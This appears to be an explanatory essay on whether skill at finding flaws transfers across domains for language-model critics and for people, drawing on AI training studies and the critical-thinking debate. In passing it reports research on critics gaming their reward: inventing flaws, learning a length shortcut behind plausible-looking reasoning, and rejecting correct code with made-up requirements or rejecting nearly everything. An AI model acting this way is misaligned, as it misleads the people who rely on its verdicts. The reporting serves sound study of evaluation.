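# Whether skill at finding flaws transfers across domains, for AI models and for people

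## What finding a flaw involves and how its transfer is measured

Finding flaws means examining something a person or machine has produced and determining what, if anything, is wrong with it. Code reviewers, auditors, copy editors and referees of scientific papers do this for a living. AI developers now train large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text) to do it too, partly because people cannot check by hand everything such models write. A critique is a written account of what is wrong with a piece of work, and where. Verification is deciding whether the work is correct, and a verifier is the person or model that decides. People and models do both in many domains, meaning kinds of work with their own subject knowledge and standards of correctness. How far skill learned in one domain carries over to another is an open question.

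A simple case is a short program that should return the largest number in a list that always holds at least one number.

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Given 3, 8 and 5, the program correctly returns 8. Given −4 and −2, it returns 0, which is not in the list. A critic must notice that something is wrong, which takes only one test with negative numbers. It must also locate the fault in the second line, which sets the starting value to zero, and explain that no negative number exceeds zero, so the program returns the starting value unchanged. Finally, it must avoid false alarms, which are reports of flaws where there are none, such as an objection to the loop or to the program's handling of empty lists.

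Now suppose that an adult with a heavy cold receives this advice: "Take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every six hours, add a cold-and-flu sachet whenever your nose is blocked, drink plenty and rest." The tablets alone come to four grams a day, the usual adult maximum, and many cold-and-flu sachets also contain paracetamol, so a person who follows the advice can overdose. The critic has the same duties as before, but each is harder. The fault lies in the combination of two instructions that are each fine alone, and in a missing warning. The critic has no test to run, and it will miss the fault if it does not know what the sachets contain. It is also unclear which parts of the advice are sound, since one reviewer might call "drink plenty" too vague and another might think it fine.

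Code and mathematics are the main verifiable domains, where tests, a proof checker or a known answer can show mechanically whether work is correct. Advice, essays and summaries are open-ended domains, where assessing quality requires judgement.

### How developers train critics

One way to train a critic is to have it imitate critiques written by people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had hired labellers write critiques of short summaries, then trained models to imitate them. In one example from their data, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. Another way is to have people score critiques, fit a reward model that predicts those scores, and use reinforcement learning to make the critic more likely to produce critiques that score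 well. OpenAI trained its code critic, CriticGPT, in roughly this way.

Where an answer key exists, developers can do without human raters. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant method for training LLM judges, which are language models that score, compare or approve outputs. The judge earns a reward of 1 if its final verdict matches the known label and 0 if it does not. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same rule in *Critique-RL* for the first stage of training critics of reasoning problems.

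This reward depends only on the verdict, not on the reasons given for it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on mathematical proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it for scoring close to the expert. On a flawed proof, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed, and made its rating part of the reward. The second model's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores did not change. Because the same model was used for training and measurement, some of the rise may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses which that model rates highly.

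All these methods need confirmed errors, which are much easier to get in some domains than in others. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) calls mathematical correctness "a free, scalable reward". For tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, Saunders and colleagues used a program to produce 100,000 problems with answers, then 100,000 judgements of whether an answer was flawed and 50,000 critiques. For summaries, they had to gather a little over 6,000 questions and answers by hand, along with human critiques. Labellers who compared two critiques agreed with one another only about 75% of the time, so the hand-made labels were noisy as well as costly.

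Open-ended work is also where developers most need a learned judge. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared mechanical verifiers with reward models as sources of reward. In mathematics and code, gains barely depended on which one was used. On open-ended tasks, improvement from training with a verifier levelled off, and further gains required a reward model. If skill at finding flaws transfers, developers can train critics where confirmed errors are easy to obtain and use them where such errors are scarce; otherwise, every open-ended domain needs its own expensive labels.

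### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

A critic may be good at one part of the job and poor at another. Saunders and colleagues separated three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating (telling whether an answer contains flaws) and critiquing (stating a flaw in words). They scored all three on one scale, the quality of the answer each ability could produce or help select. For generation, they scored a single answer. For discrimination, the model wrote two answers and used its own yes-or-no judgement to pick the better one. For critiquing, the model criticised both answers, and a human, or a program on the mechanical tasks, checked which critique exposed the more serious flaw.

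On summaries and on a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT, the models could pick the better answer more reliably than their critiques could show which one it was. On summaries, this gap did not shrink as models grew. On addition and multiple-choice reading questions, the critiques were more reliable. One explanation is that models detect flaws that they fail to put into words. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that a model might pick the better summary by recognising the writing style of a particular labeller whose summaries tend to be weak, without finding any flaw. On either explanation, a model's verdicts could improve in a new domain without the model becoming able to say what is wrong there.

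The same team tested whether critiques helped people. Labellers wrote misleading summaries, each with a planted flaw, an error inserted on purpose so that researchers know what there is to find. Other labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time working alone and 45% with critiques from the model. These percentages measure recall, the share of real flaws that a critic catches.

### Transfer, correlation and mechanism

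People who say that skill at finding flaws carries over may mean any of three claims. One is training transfer, the causal claim that practice on code makes a critic better at judging advice. Testing it requires an experiment that trains critics in one domain and examines them in the other.

Correlation of skill across domains is a weaker claim than transfer. It means that critics who do well on code also tend to do well on advice. Researchers can establish this by testing many critics on both, without training any of them. Skill can be correlated without any transfer because larger models do better at most tasks, as do people with more schooling, so scores in two domains may rise together even if practice in one does not improve skill in the other.

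A shared mechanism means that the same process inside the critic finds the flaw in both cases. Successful transfer does not prove that one exists. As *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* points out, a gain on a task that resembles the trained one may come from a strategy picked up in training or from a real improvement in the underlying skill. A critic trained on code might learn to go through a text one claim at a time. That habit could help with medical advice even if the critic recognised a bad dose and a bad line of code in entirely different ways.

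### Near and far transfer

Psychologists have argued about transfer in people for more than a century. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed the lack of progress on comparisons of "apples and oranges" and proposed nine dimensions along which a trained task and a new one can differ. Three concern what the learner has acquired. The other six describe the context: knowledge domain, physical setting, time elapsed, purpose, social setting and modality (such as reading or listening). Transfer ranges along a continuum from near, when the two situations are much alike, to far, when they share little. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, gives the example of a student applying plant biochemistry to biodiversity, which is fairly near, or to climate policy, which is much farther.

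For a critic, moving from Python programs to Java programs is near transfer. Moving from programs to advice about medicines is far transfer, because the knowledge domain and the purpose both change, and the critic can no longer run a test. Barnett and Ceci concluded that it is a mistake to look for one effect size for all far transfer. A finding about transfer between code and mathematics therefore doesn't establish whether skill transfers between code and medical advice, and there is no reason to assume that transfer is equally strong in both directions.

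For a single pair of domains, the transfer ratio gives a usable measure:

transfer ratio = (score after training elsewhere − untrained score) ÷ (score after training in the target domain − untrained score)

Suppose an untrained critic scores 50 on a mathematics test. It scores 62 after training on code, or 66 after the same amount of training on mathematics instead. The ratio is 12 divided by 16, or 0.75, so training on code produced three quarters of the gain from training on mathematics.

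A study that omits the untrained critic's score cannot establish transfer. Suppose it reports only that the code-trained critic scored 62 and the specialist scored 66. If the untrained critic also scored 62, training on code achieved nothing and the ratio is zero. If the untrained critic scored 64, training on code did harm. A reader who sees only the first two scores may still conclude that the skill transferred, because they are close. The ratio also becomes unstable when training in the target domain itself brings little improvement, because a point or two of noise in a small denominator can change the result a lot.

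### Why recall alone misleads

A transfer ratio is only as reliable as the score used to calculate it. Studies of critics often report recall, but a critic can reach perfect recall by marking everything as flawed. Discrimination matters more because it measures how well a critic tells flawed work from sound work, independent of how readily it reports flaws.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for the study of perception, separates the two. It assumes that each item gives the critic some amount of evidence of a flaw, and that the critic complains when the evidence passes a threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the average evidence from flawed items and from sound ones, in units of their spread. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, where H is recall, FA is the share of sound items flagged, and z converts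 a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A d′ of zero means the critic is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold for reporting a flaw, and a negative value means the critic leans towards reporting one. The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for flawed and sound items. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes an adjusted measure for cases where it does not. It also describes a measure that does not need this assumption but requires confidence ratings instead of verdicts alone.

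A critic that flags 80% of flawed items and 40% of sound ones has a d′ of about 1.1. One that flags 60% and 10% has a d′ of about 1.5, so it discriminates better although it catches fewer flaws. If 10 items in 100 are flawed, the first critic files 44 complaints on average, of which 8 are correct, and the second files 15, of which 6 are correct. False reports are already a problem for software maintainers. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, permanently closed their reward programme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

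The danger is that training may transfer only a readiness to complain. The next set of numbers, also invented, is for a critic tested on advice.

| Training | Flawed advice flagged | Sound advice flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| On code | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| On advice | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Measured by recall, the transfer ratio is 1, which would be perfect transfer. Measured by d′ it is zero.

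Real models behave in much this way. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and buggy versions of the same programs, and varied only how much the models had to write. When asked only for a yes or no on one benchmark, GPT-4o accepted 4 buggy programs and rejected 43 correct ones. When it also had to explain and repair any fault, it accepted no buggy programs and rejected 120 (73%) of the correct ones. The same change raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's recall from 91.5% to 94.5% and its false alarms from 25.6% to 34.1%, so d′ stayed at about 2.0. Nearly half of the reasons the five models gave for rejecting correct code were broad claims of faulty logic, often with no example of an input that would fail. Another 14% were requirements the models had made up.

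Training can shift the threshold too. Xi and colleagues found that critics rewarded only for the quality of the revised answer came to flag errors either too rarely or too readily. Some got better at judging correct answers and worse at judging incorrect ones, while others did the reverse.

There is also direct evidence that such a shift transfers. Dong and colleagues used yes-or-no questions about whether a tool would help, such as a humidifier in a dry room, to train models to be readier to act. The models also became readier to act on six other benchmarks, but their discrimination did not change. Accuracy rose for models that had been too cautious and fell for those that had been too bold. The study was about when an AI system should act, so it shows only that the same thing could happen to critics.

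In people, the nearest parallel comes from Bad News, an online game that teaches players to spot misinformation techniques. Early evaluations found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reports on a reanalysis of the earlier data that separated discrimination from bias. In all but two cases, players had become more sceptical of true and false news alike and no better at telling them apart. One of the two exceptions was a large Indian study that had used different headlines before and after the game without swapping the sets between participants. When Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the design with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets, neither discrimination nor bias changed.

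## Three views of what a good critic has learned

Suppose training on code has made a critic better at telling faulty code from sound code, and not just more likely to complain. Whether it will also be better at checking medical advice depends on what it has learned. It may have learned a general skill at spotting faulty work. It may have learned facts about programs, which are of little use elsewhere. Or it may have learned a way of examining work that helps in any domain, but only as far as the critic knows the subject. Philosophers of education and psychologists have argued over these possibilities for decades, mostly under the heading of critical thinking, and much of what they wrote applies to language models with little change.

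### A general skill

The argument for a general skill starts from the observation that the same kinds of flaws appear across domains. The earlier example program, which returned 0 for a list of negative numbers, had a missing case, and proofs and advice can have missing cases too. The examples below are invented.

| Form of flaw | In a program | In a proof | In medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A comment promises a sorted list, but the code returns it unsorted | The author assumes that n is even and later treats it as odd | "Rest completely" comes with "walk for half an hour a day" |
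| Missing case | The code fails on negative numbers | The argument covers positive numbers but not zero | The dose is for adults, but the patient is a child |
| Unsupported step | The code treats typed text as a number without checking it | The author divides by x without showing that x is not zero | The writer infers that a remedy works because one cold cleared up |
| Unmet requirement | The user wanted the three largest values and gets one | The task was to prove a claim for all n, and the author proves it for n = 2 | The patient asked what is safe in pregnancy, and the reply ignores the pregnancy |

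Several of these need no training in the field. For example, someone without medical training can see that complete rest conflicts with a daily walk.

Robert Ennis, an American philosopher of education, spent half a century listing the abilities that such checks require. Ennis (1963), in *Needed*, defined critical thinking as "the process of correctly assessing statements" and divided it into ten aspects, including deduction, finding assumptions, testing hypotheses and detecting ambiguity. Ennis (2011), in *The Nature of Critical Thinking*, widened the definition to reflective thinking about what to believe or do, and expanded the list to twelve core abilities and three auxiliary ones. Many of these are abilities to find flaws, such as noticing when a reason is irrelevant, when a word changes its meaning within an argument, or when a rival explanation fits the facts equally well. Ennis's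 criteria for judging a source include expertise, conflicts of interest and agreement with other sources. A critic who knows no pharmacology can still check for a conflict of interest by asking whether the person recommending a cold remedy also sells it.

In *On Teaching Critical Thinking*, Stephen Downes compares a logical fallacy to forgetting to carry a digit in arithmetic. It is a common form of error, distinct from an error of fact. He accepts that people who know a domain are better at finding fallacies in it, but thinks amateurs can catch some of the worst ones.

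Seymour Papert, a mathematician who helped design the Logo programming language for children, made a related argument in *Mindstorms* (1980). Papert wrote that many children believe a person either gets something or gets it wrong. Programming teaches them otherwise, because a program almost never works the first time and the programmer has to find and fix the bug. Papert hoped people would come to treat all intellectual work this way. David Klahr and Sharon Carver later tested the idea by teaching children to debug. The claim is partly about attitude, though. Someone who expects bugs will look longer for them, in code or in an essay, but may not be any better at recognising them.

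John McPeck, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, denied in *The Evaluation of Critical Thinking Programs* that lists like Ennis's describe abilities. He argued that phrases such as "recognising assumptions" and "evaluating evidence" name achievements, which people can reach in different ways. A programmer may notice a missing case by picturing a test, while a pharmacist notices one by remembering which patients cannot take the drug, and the two may have used no skill in common. McPeck compared "general reasoning ability" to being "generally speedy". People can be quick at running, typing or changing a car's muffler, but nobody supposes that a single skill called speed explains all three.

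This is a good argument against inferring a shared skill from a shared name, but it doesn't show that there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* gives a counter-example, the ability to recognise when someone has confused a necessary condition with a sufficient one. A traveller who reasons that entry requires a passport, so anyone with a passport will get in, makes the same mistake as a programmer who reasons that passwords must have eight characters, so any eight characters will do. A person who had learned to see the mistake in one case could probably see it in the other, since neither requires much special knowledge.

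Ennis held that only part of a critic's skill is general, which is easier to defend than the claim that all of it is. As early as 1963, he called it notorious that some people think critically in one area and not in another, and he asked for separate tests in fields from chemistry to auto mechanics.

### What a correct-or-incorrect label can teach

A newer argument for a general skill comes from research on training data and does not depend on a list of abilities. Developers often train LLM judges using only the labels "correct" and "incorrect". Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, argue that models will tend to learn something general from such labels because the labels carry no domain detail.

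The argument compares two kinds of feedback. Imagine a question with 1,000 equally acceptable answers, and a model that gives an acceptable one half the time, each as often as the others. Feedback that marks the answer as acceptable or not settles a question with even odds, so it carries one bit of information. Now suppose that the feedback only records whether the answer matches one particular reference answer. That happens once in 2,000 attempts. The information in a yes-or-no signal that comes up yes with probability p is

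h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which for p = 1/2000 is about 0.006 bits. Nearly every response is a "no" that the model could have predicted. To reproduce the reference answer reliably, the model would also have to learn which of the 1,000 acceptable answers the author of the data happened to choose, which takes about ten further bits and has no bearing on correctness.

Li and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let Q be the question, Y the model's output, S the feedback, and [Y] the class the output belongs to, acceptable or unacceptable. Then

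I(Y; S | Q) = I([Y]; S | Q) + I(Y; S | [Y], Q)

The left side is the information the feedback gives about the output once the question is known. The first term on the right is the part about the output's class, and the second is the part about differences between outputs within a class. For a correct-or-incorrect label the second term is zero, so the feedback carries no information about irrelevant distinctions. Li and colleagues conclude that a judge trained on such labels should carry over to other domains, and cite JudgeRLVR, a judge trained only on mathematics, as direct confirmation.

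The theorem is correct, but the conclusion about judges does not follow from it. The theorem measures what feedback reveals about an output. A judge has the output in front of it already, and what it lacks is whatever decides the label. Take the question of whether a stated daily dose of some medicine is within the adult limit, and let F be the limit. A judge that does not know F, and thinks either verdict equally likely, gains one bit from the label:

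I(F; S | Q, Y) = H(S | Q, Y) − H(S | Q, Y, F) = 1 − 0 = 1

Here H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. It is one bit before the judge knows the limit and zero afterwards, so everything the judge learns from this label is pharmacology. The judge could learn up to 10,000 bits of pharmacology from labels on 10,000 unrelated medicines, and none of that would help it review code. If we also apply the theorem to the judge's written verdicts, counting each as acceptable if it ends in the right word, it guarantees only that no feedback is used to learn the wording.

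Li and colleagues give one example of successful transfer in which researchers trained a model on mathematics with a penalty for long reasoning, applied only once its answers were reliably correct. The model's reasoning also became shorter when it wrote code, followed instructions and answered general questions. A model can tell how long a text is without knowing the subject, but it often needs that knowledge to tell whether the text is correct.

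A critic can also learn habits that it could carry into any domain but that are worthless, such as preferring long answers or rejecting everything. Li and colleagues trained a judge of mathematics, code and logic on correct solutions that all came from Google's Gemini models, which wrote at length, and incorrect ones that all came from the MiMo models, which wrote more briefly. The judge learned to tell long answers from short ones. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test set stalled, and its written reasoning still looked like careful mathematics. When the researchers mixed the sources so that length no longer predicted correctness, accuracy began to rise again. Another of their judges had to infer what a user wanted, and trained repeatedly on its own verdicts with no outside labels. It accepted fewer answers in each round until it rejected nearly everything,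 though the answers had not changed.

Li and colleagues count the length shortcut as support for their broader thesis that models learn whichever pattern in the feedback is easiest to exploit. They acknowledge that this thesis rests on observation, not on the theorem, but it suggests a reply to the point about doses. In a varied training set, a fact about one medicine helps with one or two questions, whereas a habit such as recalculating every total helps with hundreds. Training should therefore strengthen the habit more than any single fact. A large language model may also know most of the facts before its training as a judge begins, and need only learn to use them. This seems reasonable for mathematics, where a few rules cover many problems. It is less convincing for medicines, and even if it is right, the habit works only when the model knows the facts.

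### Knowledge of the subject

Suppose the earlier advice had read "take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every three hours". That is eight grams a day, twice the usual adult maximum. The sentence contains no contradiction or gap in reasoning, and it has the same form as the safe version. A reader who does not know the correct dose could not find the error, however carefully they read. On the subject-knowledge view, most serious flaws are like this, and a good critic is mainly someone who knows a lot about the subject of the work.

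In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice at one task improves performance at another only as far as the two share identical elements. A reviewer who moves from Python to Java can still use much of what they know about loops, lists and off-by-one errors, but one who moves to medical advice can reuse little besides reading and arithmetic. The theory's weakness is that it doesn't define what counts as an element. If "look for the case the author forgot" is an element, then code and medicine share it, and someone who believes in general skill could accept the theory without changing their view.

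In *Paul's Critique of Critical Thinking and Education*, McPeck (1985) argued that critical thinking consists largely of knowledge. A critical mathematician has a different kind of knowledge and skill from a critical historian because each field has its own patterns of argument. Criticising a claim also takes more understanding than thinking about it. A patient can think about a prescription, but a pharmacist knows enough to object to it. McPeck also quotes the psychologist David Ausubel, who doubted that any strategy broad enough to suit many disciplines could be specific enough to help with a particular problem. For example, the advice to check every assumption applies to any document, but it doesn't help a critic identify which assumption is false.

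The psychologist Daniel Willingham adds that words like "analyse" and "evaluate" mean different things in different fields. Literary critics and mathematicians have different standards for good evidence and valid arguments, so learning to evaluate proofs does not teach a person to evaluate readings of a poem. Willingham accepts that some principles hold in every field, but people who know a principle often fail to notice that it applies.

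In an experiment by Novick and Holyoak (1991), people read four problems with worked solutions, one of them about buying vegetables for a garden. Later they had to work out the size of a school band with between 45 and 200 members, given that one musician is left over when the band marches in twelves, eights or threes, and nobody is left over when it marches in fives. The garden problem called for the same method, the least common multiple, but only 19% of people used it. When the experimenters told people that the two problems were alike, the figure rose to 35%. A critic who has learned to find a type of flaw in code faces the same two obstacles with an essay, which are noticing the resemblance and then applying the method to the new case.

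Attempts to teach critical thinking as a separate subject have a poor record on transfer. In *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?*, written for the AFT, a US teachers' union, Willingham reports that tests of transfer from such programmes have found either no gains or modest ones that soon faded. The review *Easier Said Than Taught* (2026) finds that in higher education, teaching within a subject produces near transfer, but far transfer remains hard to achieve. Experts' skills may also transfer poorly. According to LSE's *Why students should not be taught general critical thinking skills* (2017), air-traffic controllers did no better than anyone else when researchers tested their professional skills outside their field.

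Ennis complained that McPeck offered no data, and held that the question had become empirical. McPeck answered that anyone who claims an ability exists must prove it, as with ghosts or telepathy. He added that tests of critical thinking could not settle the matter, because their designers assume that the abilities exist and then write questions to measure them. This is a serious problem for multiple-choice tests of critical thinking, but less so for tests of flaw-finding. If an experimenter replaces a safe dose in a text with a dangerous one, Ennis and McPeck can agree on whether a reader caught the error, even if they disagree about what an ability is.

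The two sides were also not always arguing about the same claim. In 1989 Ennis separated three versions of the subject-specific thesis, a clarification McPeck welcomed in his reply, *Critical Thinking and Subject Specificity* (1990). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains them, the first holds that thinking skills belong to subjects by definition. Errors that can occur in any subject, such as confusing necessary and sufficient conditions, refute it. The second holds that standards of good thinking differ between fields. This is partly true, since solving a differential equation has little in common with authenticating a Picasso, but scientists in many fields test hypotheses by the same logic. The third holds that someone who thinks critically in one area will not necessarily do so in another, which is the claim that matters for transfer and which only experiments can settle.

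The philosopher Richard Paul objected that all writing is about something, yet people can learn to write well in general, so the fact that all thinking is about something cannot rule out general thinking skills. McPeck replied that thinking and writing are different concepts, and that even in writing, most of the task is understanding the topic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McPeck never explained why thinking could not be abstracted from its topics as writing can, and that seems right. Jonathan Adler accepts that there is no single skill of reasoning but disputes what McPeck concludes from this. Even without a single skill, a critic might have a dozen separate habits that each carry over to other domains.

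Evidence that people sometimes reason well about subjects they know little about is a bigger problem for the subject-knowledge view. Scientists with doctorates seem better than most people at reasoning critically about unfamiliar material, though they still make mistakes with it. Okshevsky (1993), in *The Generalizability of Critical Thinking*, describes research in which Linda Phillips found that strong young readers use many of the same strategies as skilled adults, and that familiarity with the topic mattered less than a theory like McPeck's would suggest. McPeck explained all-round competence without a general skill by comparing a rational person to a crab, which has pincers, antennae and legs for different tasks and often uses a few of them on the same problem. On this account, a scientist who does well on an unfamiliar topic is drawing on a broad education, in statistics for instance.

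According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McPeck thought that critical abilities were specific to subjects but that the disposition to suspend judgement when beliefs conflict was general. If he was right, only the suspicion a critic learns from code might transfer to other subjects, as in the earlier invented example of a critic tested on advice.

### A shared procedure with local knowledge

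Several philosophers took positions between Ennis and McPeck. Okshevsky reports that Anthony Blair studied how to judge eyewitness and other observation reports, and David Hitchcock studied how to judge arguments by analogy. Both concluded that the standards are the same in every field but that applying them takes knowledge of the field. For example, anyone can learn to ask whether two cases are alike in the respects that matter, but it takes some medical knowledge to tell whether a mouse's liver resembles a human one in the relevant way. W. M. Davies, at the University of Melbourne, argues that the choice between general and subject-specific skill is a fallacy.

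On the shared-procedure view, training teaches a critic how to search for flaws. The critic learns to go through the work claim by claim, recalculate totals, compare the result with the request and try unusual cases. Its judgement of each claim still depends on what it knows. A review of transfer by NCVER, an Australian research centre for vocational education, gives the example of someone who applies habits of precision from mathematics to the card game bridge by checking every possible move. The habit does not help a person who does not know the rules of bridge. The review also quotes Larkin's definition of transfer as using old knowledge in a setting new enough to require new knowledge too.

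Experiments with schoolchildren fit this view. When researchers used materials such as springs to teach children in the second to fourth grades to change only one variable at a time, the children could still apply the rule seven months later with different materials and a different experimenter. The older children were more reliable. But familiarity with the subject also matters. Eighth-graders designed better experiments for keeping imaginary creatures alive than for finding out how a swimming pool's surface area affects how fast it cools. They knew that food and predators affect animals but knew much less about what affects water temperature.

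A simple model makes the view precise. Assume that a critic catches a flaw only if it knows the standard that the work violates and also examines the right place:

chance of catching a flaw = chance of knowing the standard × chance of examining the right place

In this example, which uses invented numbers, training on code raises the second factor from 0.5 to 0.8 in every domain and leaves knowledge unchanged.

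| Domain | Chance of knowing the standard | Flaws caught before training | Flaws caught after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The critic catches 60% more flaws than before in both domains, because 0.8 is 60% more than 0.5. But that means 27 more catches per 100 flaws in the familiar domain and only 9 more in the unfamiliar one. A researcher who compared percentage improvements would therefore report perfect transfer, while one who counted the extra catches would report weak transfer. Even if the critic examined everything, it would catch at most 30% of the flaws in the unfamiliar domain, because it would not recognise the rest.

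The transfer ratio depends on what training in the target domain would have taught. Suppose training on medical advice, the unfamiliar domain here, also raised the second factor to 0.8 but added no knowledge. Both kinds of training would then yield a gain of 0.09, for a ratio of 1. If training on advice also doubled the chance of knowing the standard, from 0.3 to 0.6, the critic would catch 0.48 of the flaws, a gain of 0.33. The ratio would then fall to 0.09 ÷ 0.33, or about 0.27. The search procedure transfers equally well in both cases, so a low ratio can mean that the target domain has a lot of facts to learn rather than that the procedure failed to transfer.

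One objection is that the two factors are not separate. Charles Blatz made a philosophical version of it, according to Okshevsky. He granted that principles of reasoning apply in every field, but held that people's ability to use them is tied closely to context. A pharmacist who reads the advice about tablets and sachets checks the ingredients first, because overlapping ingredients are a familiar danger. An equally diligent code reviewer might spend the time on whether "every six hours" includes the night. If where critics look depends on what they know about the field, training on code might raise the second factor for medical advice only from 0.5 to 0.55. The catch rate would then rise from 0.15 to 0.165, a gain that few experiments could detect.

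The model is still usable after this objection, but it is less definite. The multiplication holds if the second factor is the chance that a critic examines the right place given that it knows the standard, but we can no longer assume that training raises this factor equally in every domain. If training does not raise it at all outside the trained domain, the model's prediction is the same as that of the subject-knowledge view. If critics know nearly all the relevant standards, the prediction is almost the same as that of the general-skill view, since only the search is left to improve. This is the case for contradictions, because any competent reader knows that two conflicting instructions cannot both be right. It may be nearly the case for large language models in many domains, since they have read far more pharmacology, for example, than most programmers have.

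The model also describes recall alone. A critic that examines more of a document without knowing the standards may raise more false alarms too.

### What each view predicts

Researchers could separate the views by giving critics the missing facts. Two critics, identical except that one was trained on code, would review medical advice with and without a reference sheet of doses and ingredients. If the skill is general, the trained critic should do better even without the sheet. If only knowledge matters, the sheet should help both critics equally and the training should make no difference. If the critic has learned a shared procedure, the illustrative numbers give the trained critic a lead of 0.09 without the sheet and 0.27 with it, assuming the sheet raises the chance of knowing the standard from 0.3 to 0.9.

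Correlations between critics' skill in two domains are weaker evidence, because wide reading alone could make a critic good in both. They become informative when researchers compare critics who are equally knowledgeable about each subject. For the same reason, a fair test of experts outside their field compares them with people of similar education.

| View | Training transfer | Correlation across domains | Experts outside their field |
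|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | Discrimination improves in other domains, including unfamiliar ones | Strong, even among critics with equal subject knowledge | They keep much of their advantage over other educated people |
| Knowledge of the subject | Little, except where domains share facts; readiness to complain may still carry over | Only as strong as the link between knowing one subject and knowing the other | They do about as well as other educated people |
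| Shared procedure with local knowledge | Similar proportional gains, but large absolute gains only where the critic knows the standards | Positive, but weaker where knowledge is uneven | They search well but miss flaws that depend on facts they lack, and improve once they have those facts |

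## Whether critics trained on code improve at mathematics, and the reverse

These predictions are easiest to test on code and mathematics, because work in both can be verified. Transfer between the two should also be relatively easy, because they share arithmetic, logic and a step-by-step form, and language models are trained on a great deal of both. If training on one did nothing for the other, transfer to medical advice would be unlikely. An improvement would be consistent with either a general skill or a shared procedure, since the critic has already learned most of the standards it needs.

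### Two critics and two tests

The cleanest design is to train one critic on code and another on mathematics, then test both critics in both domains. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Cerebras did this in *CoRPO*, training both critics from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

Each test item gives the critic a question and two answers, one correct and one incorrect, both written by Qwen3-8B. For code, the researchers ran tests to find out which answer was correct. For mathematics, a program compared the final answers with the known correct answer. The critic writes an analysis and then rates each answer −2, −1, 1 or 2, from very confident that it is incorrect to very confident that it is correct. The reward depends on the rating of the correct answer minus the rating of the incorrect one.

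| Difference in ratings | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| 0, −1 or −2 | −1 |
| −3 or −4 | −2 |

If the critic scores the correct answer at 2 and the incorrect answer at −1, the difference is 3 and it earns the full reward. If it scores both at 2, it earns −1, the same as for mildly preferring the wrong answer.

The code critic trained on 4,890 examples and the mathematics critic on 3,507. The tests contained 196 pairs of programs and 157 pairs of mathematical solutions. Each critic judged every pair 16 times. The scores below are each critic's average accuracy, in percent, after training with GRPO, the standard reinforcement learning method for such tasks.

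| Training | Score on code | Score on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| On code | 67.1 | 60.2 |
| On mathematics | 47.0 | 63.0 |

The code critic came within 2.8 points of the mathematics critic on mathematics, but the mathematics critic fell 20.1 points short of the code critic on code. With so few pairs, the chance selection of test questions can easily move a score by 4 points. That could account for the 2.8-point gap, but the 20.1-point gap is too large to explain that way.

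Garg and colleagues also split the scores by difficulty.

| Test | Difficulty | Trained on code | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Easy | 94.5 | 95.3 |
| Mathematics | Medium | 78.2 | 75.2 |
| Mathematics | Hard | 35.7 | 41.1 |
| Code | Easy | 95.8 | 90.1 |
| Code | Medium | 93.1 | 62.5 |
| Code | Hard | 53.4 | 31.3 |

On mathematics, the code critic scored slightly higher than the mathematics critic on medium problems, slightly lower on easy ones and 5.4 points lower on hard ones. The mathematics critic handled easy programs but trailed the code critic by more than 30 points on medium ones.

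### What the scores leave open

These results don't establish that skill transfers well from code to mathematics and badly in the other direction. To compare the two directions, we need a transfer ratio for each, which is the gain from training elsewhere divided by the gain from training in the target domain. Calculating those gains requires Qwen3-8B's score before any training, which Garg and colleagues do not list beside these results. The next table shows how much the ratios depend on the missing score.

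| Assumed untrained score | Ratio from code to mathematics | Ratio from mathematics to code |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.78 | −0.18 |

If the untrained model scored 50 on code, training on mathematics made it worse at code. The model may also have started from different scores on the two tests. If it began at 59 on mathematics and 30 on code, the ratios would be 0.30 and 0.46, and training on mathematics would have transferred better. The experiment shows that the mathematics critic was a poor substitute for a code specialist, but not that it had learned nothing useful for code.

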